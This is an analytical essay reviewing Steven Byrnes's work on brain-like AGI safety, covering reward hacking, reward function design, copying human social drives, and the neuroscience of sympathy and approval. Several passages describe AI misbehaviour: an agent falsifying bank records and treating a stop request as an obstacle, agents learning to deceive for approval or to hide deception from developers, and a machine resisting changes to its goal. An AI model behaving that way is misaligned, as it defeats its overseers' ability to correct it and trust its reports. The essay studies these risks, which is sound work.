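Jeff Hawkins presents his case against catastrophic risk in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He argues that the cortex learns a model of the world, and that a model has no more goals than a map. A general can plan an attack with the same map a trader uses to plan a route. Hawkins attributes greed and aggression to older parts of the brain, which he says engineers needn't copy. He also thinks a machine is unlikely to carry out our first request and then ignore a later request to stop.

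This is a good argument about a machine that only answers questions, but Byrnes replies that builders want machines that act, and those need a way to choose between plans. The shop agent had no greed or aggression. It altered the bank's records because its only goal was to raise the balance, and a request to stop would have been another obstacle. If the older brain supplies the goals, as Hawkins believes, the machine's safety depends on what engineers replace that part with.

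### Whether human text supplies human values

Today's language models provide a more practical reason for optimism. They learned from a huge amount of human writing and mostly behave decently, especially after further training on human feedback, so a brain-like system might also absorb human values from the same text. Byrnes accepts that language models' good behaviour is real, if limited, evidence about those models.

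He doesn't expect it to carry over, because brains use observations differently. When a language model learns to predict that the next letter is "a", it also learns to output "a", so learning to predict a kind reply is much the same as learning to give one. A person who predicts what someone else will say doesn't automatically say it. If she sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream, she learns how to get ice cream, but without social drives she has no reason to join the queue unless she wants some. A brain-like system could read every book on ethics and learn only what people approve of. People imitate each other, but they tend to copy those they admire and avoid copying those they despise.

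This reply is convincing for a system that learns only as Byrnes describes. But builders might instead add continuous learning to a language model, and some of its humanlike habits could survive. Byrnes would expect those habits to matter less as more of the system's ability came from reinforcement learning.

Human feedback is a weaker substitute for social drives. If an agent hasn't learned good habits from text, feedback gives it a reason to get approval by any means that works, including deception.

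### Whether developers would catch the fault

Developers have strong reasons to fix reward hacking, since customers don't want to buy an agent that fakes its results. One commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton suggested that developers may have to solve this problem before they can make extremely capable systems, and that the solution would also give them tools for alignment. Byrnes expected the debugging loop to keep working for a while. He thought o3's dishonesty was a minor training problem that companies would soon correct without new ideas. The reports from 2026 suggest that this was too optimistic.

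He thinks the loop will fail when an agent can foresee that its developers will correct it and can plan around the correction. There may be warnings first, such as clumsy attempts at deception. But if developers respond by changing the reward until they no longer see deception, they may only have selected an agent that hides it better, and they would probably believe they had solved the problem.

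How much warning developers get depends partly on how long agents can attempt deception but not get away with it. They would get little if agents take two years to reach superintelligence, as Byrnes estimates. Slower progress would give them more failures to learn from, provided they investigated the causes instead of training away the symptoms.

### What reward function design contains now

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a field of reward function design, complaining that a typical reinforcement learning textbook has only a few paragraphs on choosing the reward. He rates this research four stars out of five, or five if it focuses on alignment.

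He lists curiosity, reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning among the field's existing ideas. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress. If a boat gains a point for every metre towards the finish and loses one for every metre back, going in circles earns it nothing overall. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want by observing their behaviour.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a related method that treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. Suppose the designer tested a robot only on grass and dirt and wrote a reward that doesn't mention lava. If the robot later comes across lava, it can infer that she never considered it and go around. This works only if the robot can represent the alternatives she might have meant, which is hard when its concepts are learned.

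Byrnes has also considered halting updates to an agent's desires before they fit the reward too closely, but he has no solution to the dilemma this creates. If the updates continue for too long, the agent learns to exploit every error in the reward. If they stop too early, the agent's desires depend on accidents of its training and may guide it poorly in new situations.

Companies put a great deal of work into rewards for language models, so calling the whole field tiny would be misleading. Byrnes's complaint is more convincing when he limits it to rewards that would make a powerful agent care about people for their own sake. He asks researchers who propose such agents to publish pseudocode for the reward function so that others can look for ways to exploit it. A funder could ask for the same before paying for the agent.

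## Deciding whether human social drives are worth copying

Nobody knows how to write a reward that would make a powerful agent care about people. The human brain has a reward system that often makes people care about each other, so an obvious idea is to copy it. Byrnes calls a machine built this way a social-instinct AGI. Its designers would work out the innate circuits behind human social and moral feelings, change the ones they disliked and put the result in the machine's steering subsystem. They would trust the machine because they understood the drives that its goals grew out of, even though they had not chosen the goals themselves.

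The designers of a controlled AGI start with a goal instead, such as inventing a better solar cell without harmful side effects, or doing whatever a supervisor asks. They then choose rewards and inspect the machine's internal workings to make it pursue that goal. A builder could also combine the two approaches, for example by giving the solar-cell AGI some sympathy as a safeguard. Byrnes wants people to work on both kinds, but he is more optimistic about social-instinct AGI because there is no example of a controlled one in nature. If copying human drives turned out to be a bad idea, it would matter much less whether neuroscientists understood those drives before they understood the cortex.

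### What humans prove

Many people keep promises, help strangers and worry about the suffering of animals, so a working design exists for a general intelligence that cares about others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes adds that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently humanlike machines presumably can too, and if people can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. But people get good results partly because hardly anyone is powerful enough to ignore everyone else, and a very capable machine with the same motives might be that powerful.

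Parents are the best human example of the strong caring for the weak. In *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI?*, a father writes that he would put his children's interests before his own in most conflicts, though he concedes that many parents neglect or abuse their children. Parents also care far more about their own children than about other people's. A machine would need to feel something similar towards billions of people unrelated to it.

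Economists have measured how generously people treat someone who can't retaliate. In the dictator game, one person gets some money, often $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger. Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of more than 100 studies found that players gave away 28 percent on average. But when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran the game in 1994 so that not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, nearly two-thirds of the players kept everything. Some people still give when nobody is watching, but people give much less overall, and a very capable machine could often make sure it wasn't watched.

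### Power without equals

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1999 that hunter-gatherer bands stay fairly equal because their members ridicule, shun and occasionally kill anyone who tries to dominate them. If he is right, human social drives evolved among people who could gang up on a bully, so there was little selection pressure for those drives to work in someone whom nobody could stop.

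Byrnes argues both sides of this question in a dialogue with himself. His pessimist says that people are honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, whereas a superintelligence could find plans in which getting caught was unthinkable, or could brainwash people into adoring it. His optimist answers that people take pride in virtues nobody sees. Some care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. The optimist also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed sane and humble despite having great power in Singapore for 30 years. Lee's critics would object that he jailed opponents without trial. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a particular kind of mind.

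In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes explains that powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies because they choose company that approves of them, and the people they choose are very eager to please them. Unlike any dictator, a digital mind could also make a thousand copies of itself and enjoy their approval instead of ours.

Kate Manne, in *Humanism*, argues that the role of failing to see victims as people is often overstated in explanations of cruelty. People may humiliate someone because they see him as a human rival. On her view, designers who want to prevent cruelty in a machine would have to give it a broad enough idea of who counts as a person and also deal with whatever makes people cruel to rivals.

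Safe AI may not need humanlike motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Even slightly flawed human motives would be a problem in a machine that pursued its own long-term aims as hard as it could, but he doesn't think people need to build one. His argument is most convincing for AI of intermediate ability. If brain-like AGI passed through that stage as quickly as Byrnes expects, there would be little time to use intermediate systems to make later ones safe.

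### Building something with human needs

Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would be conscious whether or not its designers copied human social drives. If he is right, its drives would determine what could hurt it. A machine that wanted company and approval could suffer from neglect. Developers would probably train and delete many versions before they got one they liked.

Developers could try to remove the wish for independence so that the machine would be content to serve. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that it is wrong to design a being that deserves humanlike moral consideration and make it undervalue its own interests. Byrnes expects that some people would campaign for charming machines to have rights, pride and ambitions of their own. If the campaign succeeded, developers might put back the drives they had removed.

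### Editing the drives

Designers don't have to copy jealousy or spite just because people have them. Byrnes proposes that a single circuit produces several social rewards. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's pain unpleasant. Approval Reward does the same when the friend's feelings are about oneself. With enemies the effect reverses, which leads to spite and picking fights. His description amounts roughly to

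reward = f × s × p

where f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, s is how much the encounter matters, and p is how pleasant the other person's feelings seem. If s is 1 and p is −5, a friend's pain produces a reward of −5 and an enemy's pain produces +5. A designer who kept f positive would remove both hostile rewards with one change.

This would be an elegant edit, but nobody has found the circuit. If Byrnes is right that people recognise an emotion partly by briefly simulating it, a machine that had never felt spite might also misread spiteful people. He suggests it may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

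Evidence that the drives are separable is mixed. Byrnes has an intuition, which he doesn't test, that the circuits behind jealousy and compassion don't overlap much. He also notes that individual drives are much stronger in some people than in others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some of them sought human company. Selection can evidently change at least one social reaction a great deal and still leave a viable animal. Belyaev's team also reported floppy ears and patchy coats, though Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that some of these traits were already present in the farm foxes he started with.

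People's sympathy seems to depend on rivalry. Tania Singer and colleagues reported in 2006 that men's brains responded less to the pain of someone who had cheated in a game, and that areas linked to reward became more active. This fits Byrnes's single circuit whose sign can change, but two circuits that inhibit each other could produce the same result. A commenter on *Social drives 1* cites older work by Abraham Tesser and colleagues, who found that being outperformed at something you care about is more threatening when the winner is close to you. Dividing people into friends and enemies may therefore be too simple.

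#### Removing status-seeking

If Byrnes is right, removing status-seeking from a machine while keeping sympathy could be disastrous. He traces most status-seeking to Approval Reward, which he also credits with helpfulness, pride in honesty and respect for social norms. A machine with sympathy alone would try to give people as much pleasure as possible, and might drug them against their will, like the robot in his critique of LeCun.

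It might also resist correction. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes observes that people often welcome changes in their own values, and he thinks this is because their friends admire this openness. A machine whose only goal was to cure cancer would have a reason to prevent any change to that goal.

Other accounts of norm-following lead to different predictions. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the view that people have a dedicated psychological system for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing violators. If so, designers might be able to copy that system and leave out status-seeking. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes disputes that people inherit such a system genetically and offers a cultural explanation. If she is right, there may be no norm circuit to copy, and the machine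 would have to acquire norms from its upbringing. If Cannell is right that status-seeking grows out of a general wish for control, designers also couldn't remove it as a separate circuit.

Removing the wish to be feared looks less risky. *Social status part 2/2* treats it as a separate innate drive from the wish to be liked, so a machine might have no desire to intimidate people and still care what they think of it.

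### Drives and upbringing

Raising an AI in a loving family, as is often suggested, may not work if the AI lacks human social instincts. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and some of those people were badly injured. *Endogenous alignment* points out that adults can teach a toddler to say "please" and not to hit because children have instincts that make them teachable. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval pass on norms by acting as reward and punishment. A learner that didn't care about approval would therefore fail to learn many of those norms.

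Behaviour geneticists use twins to estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so a simple estimate is

share due to genes = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

In 2020 Lior Abramson and colleagues combined twin studies of empathy. For emotional empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings, they attributed about 48 percent of the variation to genes and about zero to growing up in the same family. For the ability to work out what others feel, they attributed 27 percent to genes and 12 percent to the shared family environment. Twin studies estimate these shares by comparing identical and fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores on an empathy test correlated at 0.48 and fraternal twins' at 0.24, genes would account for 48 percent of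 the variation. The family share would be twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, which is zero in this example.

Upbringing could still matter a lot despite these percentages. Nearly all the twins grew up with people who fed them, talked to them and responded to them, and an influence everyone shares can't explain why people differ. Genes can also act through experience. Byrnes suggests, for example, that some children are prone to social trauma and would have found something traumatic in almost any family. Twin studies also don't show whether the relevant genes affect the steering subsystem or the way the cortex learns.

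From 2000, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 institutionalised Romanian children, all under three, to foster families or continued institutional care. When the children were 12, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues found that boys in the foster group were less callous than boys in the other group, but found no such benefit for girls. A separate study followed 165 Romanian children adopted by British families. Those who had spent more than six months in institutions had more lasting problems, including indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, though about a fifth of them had none. These children presumably began life with ordinary human drives, so the drives alone are not enough for healthy social development when the usual care is missing.

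An AI could grow up with little live human contact. If it learned 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could get through 20 years of recorded experience in about a week, but 2,000 hours of live conversation would still take 12 weeks. Companies racing each other would be tempted to skip the conversation. Byrnes has suggested that videos could replace much of it. In his 2026 notes, he thinks videos could teach sympathy but not the wish for approval, because the people in them don't react to the AI.

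Unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire, designers could choose whose approval the machine wanted. But learning to seem honest to those people might be easier for the machine than learning to be honest, so Byrnes hopes to get honesty another way. He thinks some people who hate being confused come to admire others who explain things clearly, and then take pride in explaining things clearly themselves.

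### How good the copy has to be

A social-instinct AGI would differ from every human in its experience, and probably in its drives and intelligence too, so the fact that most people are safe wouldn't show that it was. Byrnes says its designers would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which would fill a textbook that nobody has written. He hopes that a fifth of the circuitry might explain four-fifths of human social behaviour. Even then, the missing circuits could be the ones that restrain the others.

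The strength of each drive matters as well. Suppose a machine can drug everyone into bliss, which would add 100 units of pleasure and earn 20 units of disapproval. If a is the weight it gives to disapproval, the plan is worth

100 − 20a

compared with leaving people alone. The machine rejects the plan if a is more than 5. If it then invents a drug that adds 1,000 units of pleasure, a has to be more than 50, so a setting that worked in tests would fail. Byrnes argues that some range of settings should work, because very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else, but he doesn't know what the range is. He might also object that pride can rule out a plan altogether, and isn't just another quantity to trade against pleasure. Whether human pride really works like that is one of the most useful things researchers could find out.

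Some mistakes would be much worse than others. Leaving out embarrassment might do little harm. A mistake about who counts as a person could make the machine as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or lead it to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. If f had the wrong sign, the machine would enjoy human suffering, which could be worse than indifference.

Incomplete knowledge could still help with either kind of AGI. If researchers learned how the brain attaches a reward to a concept learned by the cortex, designers could try the same method with sympathy or with a goal such as helpfulness. It would also help to understand how people avoid sympathy. People sometimes stop paying attention to others' suffering because it is unpleasant to think about, and any machine whose reward depends on its own thoughts about people might learn to do the same.

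The plan Byrnes currently prefers needs only some of the human drives. He would build an AI that loves working out the truth and explaining it, and have it advise people about the dangers of superintelligence without acting on its own. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the others seem worse to him. Next, he intends to compare personality research with his theory of social drives, hoping to learn which innate differences make some people more truthful or more respectful of what others want.

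## Specifying social drives from behaviour

Anyone who wants to give a machine sympathy or pride in honesty has to write it down as a rule that turns certain inputs into reward. People can often work out what a device does without opening it. For example, someone can learn a thermostat's rule by warming and cooling the room. If researchers could learn the rules behind social drives by watching people and animals, they would need much less new data from the hypothalamus and brainstem. That would weaken the second premise of the worry, which is that researchers can't find such rules without slow experiments on brains.

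### From a behaviour to a rule

A researcher could try it in six steps:

1. Pick a behaviour, such as a newly hatched bird following its mother.
2. Check that it is innate, for example by raising animals without the experience that might have taught it.
3. Find the cue that triggers it, by presenting models that differ in one feature at a time.
4. Propose a rule that turns the cue into a reward or a reaction.
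5. Build the rule into a simulated learner and let the learner grow up.
6. Compare the learner with real animals or people, especially in situations that played no part in step 4.

Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, are good at finding the cues that trigger innate behaviour. Herring gull chicks, for example, get food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. Around 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck tested chicks with a range of models and found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than an accurate model of a gull's head. Ethologists call a cue like the red spot a sign stimulus. It is simple enough for an innate circuit to detect and for an experimenter to identify using painted cardboard models.

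Researchers have studied imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to an object it sees soon after hatching, with both experiments and simulations. In 1994 Randall O'Reilly and Mark Johnson built a neural network that drew on the anatomy of the chick's brain and reproduced several findings about real chicks. Byrnes (2022, revised March 2025), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, proposes a rule for geese. A crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, responds to anything roughly like a mother. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the detector trains a predictor that receives detailed visual information:

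new output = old output + rate × (detector − old output)

Suppose the detector outputs 1 for a red box and the learning rate is ½. After three looks, the predictor's output for the box rises from 0 to 0.875. After hour 16 the learning rate drops to zero, so the predictor keeps responding to red boxes and never learns to respond to blue balls. The gosling gets a reward for being near whatever makes the predictor respond.

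Byrnes says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply, and experiments on chicks suggest that his rule needs changing. Chicks raised in the dark can imprint at an age when other chicks no longer do, and experimenters have got chicks to switch their attachment to a new object. A learning rate that falls with experience but never quite reaches zero would fit these results better than one that depends on age, and this correction can be made without looking inside a brain.

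In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues damaged a small region of the forebrain in chicks that had imprinted on an object. The chicks no longer recognised the object but still preferred hen-like shapes. This supports Byrnes's division between a crude detector and a learned predictor, which behavioural evidence had suggested but not established.

It's harder to show that a human drive is innate. Byrnes argues that the wish to be liked is innate because young children have it when it brings them no obvious benefit, and because he thinks it exists in every culture. He also says he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for him. His last argument is that people in the same culture differ greatly in how much they want to be liked, as they do in sensitivity to pain, whereas nearly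 everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. This argument is weak, since different experiences can also make people differ.

Even in animals, a drive called "innate" can depend on experience. Gilbert Gottlieb found that ducklings normally prefer their own species' maternal call at hatching, but that this preference depends partly on hearing their own calls inside the egg. A builder can copy such a drive only if the rule includes that experience.

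### The symbol grounding problem

Most of what matters in human social life is much harder to detect than a red spot. You may be delighted if Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, but alarmed if Jun tells you the same about Fang. The two sentences sound nearly alike, but your cortex has learned different things about Xiu and Fang. Somehow a circuit specified by the genome has to respond to that knowledge, although nobody could have predicted where your cortex would store it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, a term that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced in 1990 for the question of how symbols get their meaning.

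In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees but can't know before training which connections will hold its concept of a tree. Turner concludes that the genome can't contain a circuit that detects thoughts about death, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. The genome can contain a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place. He infers that human values come from fairly simple innate circuits acting on what people learn.

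One could reply that the concept of a person might end up in about the same place in everyone's brain. Turner points out that people blind from birth use much of their cortex differently, yet still care about others. He put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with Richard Ngo, then cut it to 3.

Turner's argument against direct wiring is strong if the cortex learns from scratch. But the genome could also reach a concept indirectly, by supplying a few crude examples of a tree, for instance, from which a learning circuit could find the cortical activity that goes with them. A reviewer of Turner's post made the related point that the brain's older circuits controlled the body before there was a cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting what they will do. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking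 man with a weapon can therefore set off the old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but wanted evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

Turner and Quintin Pope later developed shard theory, an account of how people acquire values through learning. *The heritability of human values* criticises the theory using findings from behaviour genetics. But those findings don't refute Turner's point about wiring, because a gene that strengthens one innate reward could make people's political opinions heritable without the genome containing anything about politics.

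### Crude detectors and trained predictors

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes an indirect route of this kind and illustrates it with a spider. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to skittering shapes and sets off fear. A predictor, probably in or near the amygdala, receives activity from the cortex and learns to output the same reaction. The predictor connects to the steering subsystem at a fixed place, so the steering subsystem never has to find the concept of a spider. Once the predictor has learned this, being told there's a spider behind you is enough to frighten you.

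If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appears, the predictor could learn to associate the wrong thing with fear. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while you attend to what you see.

The same parts can produce a simple social reaction, such as young children's fear of strangers. In his account, innate detectors for a nearby adult trigger fear unless the child's predictors signal comfort. A friendly stranger who stays and plays gradually trains the predictors to signal it. Since this fear usually appears in the second half of a baby's first year, the rule also needs something to switch it on.

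Sympathy is harder because the steering subsystem has to respond to someone else's feelings. Byrnes proposes the following sequence:

1. You notice your friend Zoe. Innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people turn on a signal that means roughly "I'm thinking about a person".
2. This signal briefly takes your attention off your own bodily feelings. The part of your cortex that represents feelings settles into whatever state best fits the rest of your thoughts, which are about Zoe.
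3. A predictor that has learned from your own stress now responds to the idea of stress, although you are calm.
4. The predictor doesn't learn from the mismatch, because its learning rate is zero while your attention is off your own body.
5. Because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the output as Zoe's feeling. It issues a reward or punishment that depends on whether she is a friend or an enemy and how much the encounter matters.

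All this takes a fraction of a second. You needn't imagine Zoe's point of view, as you would in ordinary empathy.

Without the fourth step, sympathy would fade. Suppose that seeing a friend stub his toe makes your pain predictor output 0.4, while your own pain is 0. If the predictor moved halfway towards 0 each time, its output would be about 0.01 after five stubbed toes.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because a brain's learned estimates of reward naturally generalise from oneself to others. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, copying the cortical algorithm may be enough to produce some empathy. Byrnes's argument implies that this empathy would soon disappear unless the builder also copied something like the fourth step.

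People can also learn to care about someone through ordinary rewards. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which participants came to care more about a person whose happiness had been linked to rewards for themselves. The effect continued after the rewards stopped. Byrnes expects learned desires to fade once they no longer predict reward, so it would be useful to know whether this concern for the other person lasts for months.

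### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

The sequence above produces Sympathy Reward, and Byrnes thinks it also produces Approval Reward without any extra parts. When Zoe turns and makes eye contact, your detectors for people respond strongly, so you are especially sensitive to her feelings. She is also thinking about you at that moment. If 80 of the 100 units of reward the circuit gives you in a day come at such moments, you will learn mainly to want Zoe to be pleased with you, and less to want her to be pleased in general.

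This could explain why some people care much more about being admired than about being kind, even though both motives come from one circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a person across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, would get most of the reward when others pay attention to them. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, reacting readily to people in the distance but finding eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

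Since the predictors respond to thoughts, people can also reward themselves by imagining approval. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 2* that he wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, and he thinks it is part of what we call pride. He uses it to explain why people follow norms when they are alone and why they choose the norms they do. For example, a 13-year-old is impressed by 17-year-olds and copies them, but ignores 40-year-olds.

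Byrnes has already revised one part of the theory because of everyday observation. He used to think people want approval from those they like or admire, but he now thinks they want it from those who seem important to them, such as a boss they only mildly like. His nine-year-old longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

*Social drives 1* adds that, besides looking away, people can escape unpleasant sympathy by deciding that the sufferer is fine, seeing him as an enemy or no longer seeing him as a person. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

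It is less clear why people punish others for breaking norms. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that if nobody had ever punished dishonesty, punishing a liar wouldn't show that you value honesty, so it would earn you no approval. Byrnes replied that people learn from many everyday conflicts that someone who is angry at a person probably dislikes what that person is doing. For example, Alice wants pizza and gets angry with her sister Beth for pushing for sushi. Carol can then win Doris's approval by getting angry at somebody who does what Doris dislikes. This answer is plausible, but it needs a rule for when a friend becomes an enemy, and Byrnes hasn't worked one out.

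### What would count against the theory

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less confident about the particular social drives, which he calls "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he released a third version of the paper as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which still presents the theory as a sketch.

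The theory does make some claims that experiments could refute:

- Social drives can respond directly only to what others feel. They can't respond to what others see or believe, because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and excitement but none for saxophones. If infants found it rewarding that an adult had seen a toy, whatever the adult felt about it, Byrnes would be wrong. The infants who pointed more when an adult was excited as well as attentive fit his claim.
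- Seeing a person briefly takes attention away from one's own body. An experimenter could test whether people become worse at noticing their heartbeats just after they see a face, compared with an equally striking object.
- People can't see someone as a friend and an enemy at the same moment. A commenter on *Social drives 1* objected that people feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing him. Byrnes thinks that people in such cases switch rapidly between two ways of seeing someone. Evidence of both reactions at once would count against him.
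- People who are hard to excite, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes hasn't checked this, and says it isn't a strong prediction.

The theory may be too flexible for behavioural evidence to refute. One woman wrote to Byrnes that she felt almost no concern for others but cared intensely about what they thought of her. He suggested that she might have trouble noticing her own emotions, or might have learned long ago to shut out painful sympathy. Either explanation could be true, but if excitability, attention and learned avoidance can all vary from person to person, the theory rules out few personalities.

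### Why behaviour underdetermines reward

Any attempt to infer drives from behaviour faces a more general problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published some of the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, showed that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward function fits if, in every situation s, the action a* that the agent takes is at least as good as every alternative a:

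Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a)

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all actions equally good. A woman who returns a lost wallet might get a reward of 5 for returning it and 0 for keeping it, or 0 for returning it and −5 for keeping it. In the first case she enjoys being honest, and in the second she only avoids feeling bad. Ng and Russell suggested choosing rewards that give the agent's actions a clearly higher expected total future reward than the alternatives, and preferring simpler rewards. This is a sensible way to choose between rewards that fit equally well, but it may not pick the ones that evolved.

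Ng and Russell assumed that the agent chooses well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in 2018 and treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns:

behaviour = planner(reward)

The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into actions. A woman who always returns wallets might be rewarded for returning them and plan well. She might instead be rewarded for keeping them and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would benefit her. Or she might have no reward at all and return wallets by rote.

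Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the last two, even though they seem contrived. Explanations like these take hardly more space to write down than the behaviour itself, and no full explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter than that. A realistic account of human goals and biases would probably be longer. To choose it, a researcher has to assume something about how people plan that can't be inferred from their behaviour.

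For innate drives, the missing planner is largely the answer to question A, how the brain's learning algorithm works. Someone who understood cortical learning could rule out perverse planners and so learn much more about drives from the same behaviour. Progress on A would then speed up progress on B, but only after someone had the algorithm that makes the worry urgent.

Experimenters can also vary the agent's environment. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed that if the kind of planner is known, observing the agent in sufficiently different environments can determine its reward function up to a constant. Reward in a brain is also a physical signal, so researchers can try to record it.

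### The returned wallet

A person might return a wallet out of sympathy for the owner, a wish for approval or fear of punishment. Suppose the value of returning it is

a × L + b × V + c × P − m

where L is the owner's loss, V is how visible the choice is to others, P is the penalty for keeping the wallet and m is the appeal of the money. The finder returns the wallet if the total is positive. Let L, V and P be 1 and m be 2. A purely sympathetic finder has a = 3, with b and c at zero. The other two finders have only b = 3 or only c = 3. All three get a total of 1 and return the wallet, but they respond differently when an experimenter changes the situation:

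| Situation | Sympathetic finder | Approval-seeking finder | Fearful finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | returns it | returns it | returns it |
| The owner loses nothing (L = 0) | keeps it | returns it | returns it |
| Nobody will know (V = 0) | returns it | keeps it | returns it |
| There is no penalty (P = 0) | returns it | returns it | keeps it |

In real life, an act that nobody sees usually goes unpunished too. A laboratory experiment could keep the penalty but remove the audience by having a computer deduct a fine without revealing who paid it.

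Alain Cohn and colleagues came close to such an experiment in 2019. They handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner for 40 percent of wallets without money and 51 percent of those with about $13. In three countries the researchers also compared wallets with and without a key, which was useful to the owner but worthless to the finder. The key raised the rate by about nine percentage points. Security cameras made no clear difference.

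These results suggest that sympathy matters and that fear of punishment isn't the main motive. They don't rule out a wish for approval, because the staff had just met the person who handed in the wallet and could imagine a grateful owner.

If Byrnes is right that imagined approval is rewarding, someone who returns a wallet in complete secrecy could still be seeking approval rather than acting out of sympathy for the owner. He compares a secret misdeed to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which is unnerving even if you know the spider can't get out. A better test would keep the choice secret but change whom the finder is thinking about. If thinking about friends who admire cunning makes people keep more wallets, they were probably seeking approval, because those thoughts should affect sympathy for the owner much less.

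None of this shows which motives are innate, because adults have had decades to learn them. Experiments with small children are more informative. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The pupils shrank about equally whether the child or someone else helped, but stayed wider if nobody did. The children apparently cared that the adult got help, not just about getting credit. But by age two, they could already have learned that bad things tend to follow when an adult is upset.

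Batson has spent decades on a similar question in adults. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he argues that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched a woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. When they could easily leave, 91 percent of those who thought she was similar to them offered to help, compared with 18 percent of those who thought she was different. If the students had only wanted to stop feeling bad, more of the first group should have left. But Byrnes could reply that leaving doesn't stop someone from thinking about her.

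### Evolutionary psychology as a source of guesses

To find candidate drives to test, evolutionary psychologists ask what problems our ancestors faced repeatedly and what mechanisms would have solved them. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, hope this approach will turn the study of humanity into a precise and fast-moving natural science.

At its best, the approach yields something close to an input-output rule. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that people recognise siblings by two cues. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, while a younger child has to rely on how long the two have lived together. In a survey of about 600 people, these cues predicted how much people helped a sibling and how much the idea of incest disgusted them. The cues are simple enough for crude detectors and trained predictors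 to pick up. However, the evidence comes from questionnaires.

Other guesses have failed, including the belief of many evolutionary psychologists that women prefer more masculine faces when they are fertile. In 2018 Benedict Jones and colleagues tested 584 women repeatedly and found no good evidence that hormone levels affected this preference.

Critics of evolutionary psychology object to its standards of evidence more than to the idea that evolution shaped the mind. Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2014), in *From computers to cultivation*, say the dispute is about how much evolutionary ideas add and how rigorously people test them. Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind* reports that some scholars find the grandest claims poorly supported. Narvaez, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Evolutionary Psychology*, consider the best-known school too narrow. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams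 replies that researchers can start by explaining a known fact if they then look for new evidence. For sex differences in aggression, for example, he recommends comparing cultures, prenatal hormones and related species. These checks can show that a trait probably evolved, but they don't specify the reward behind it.

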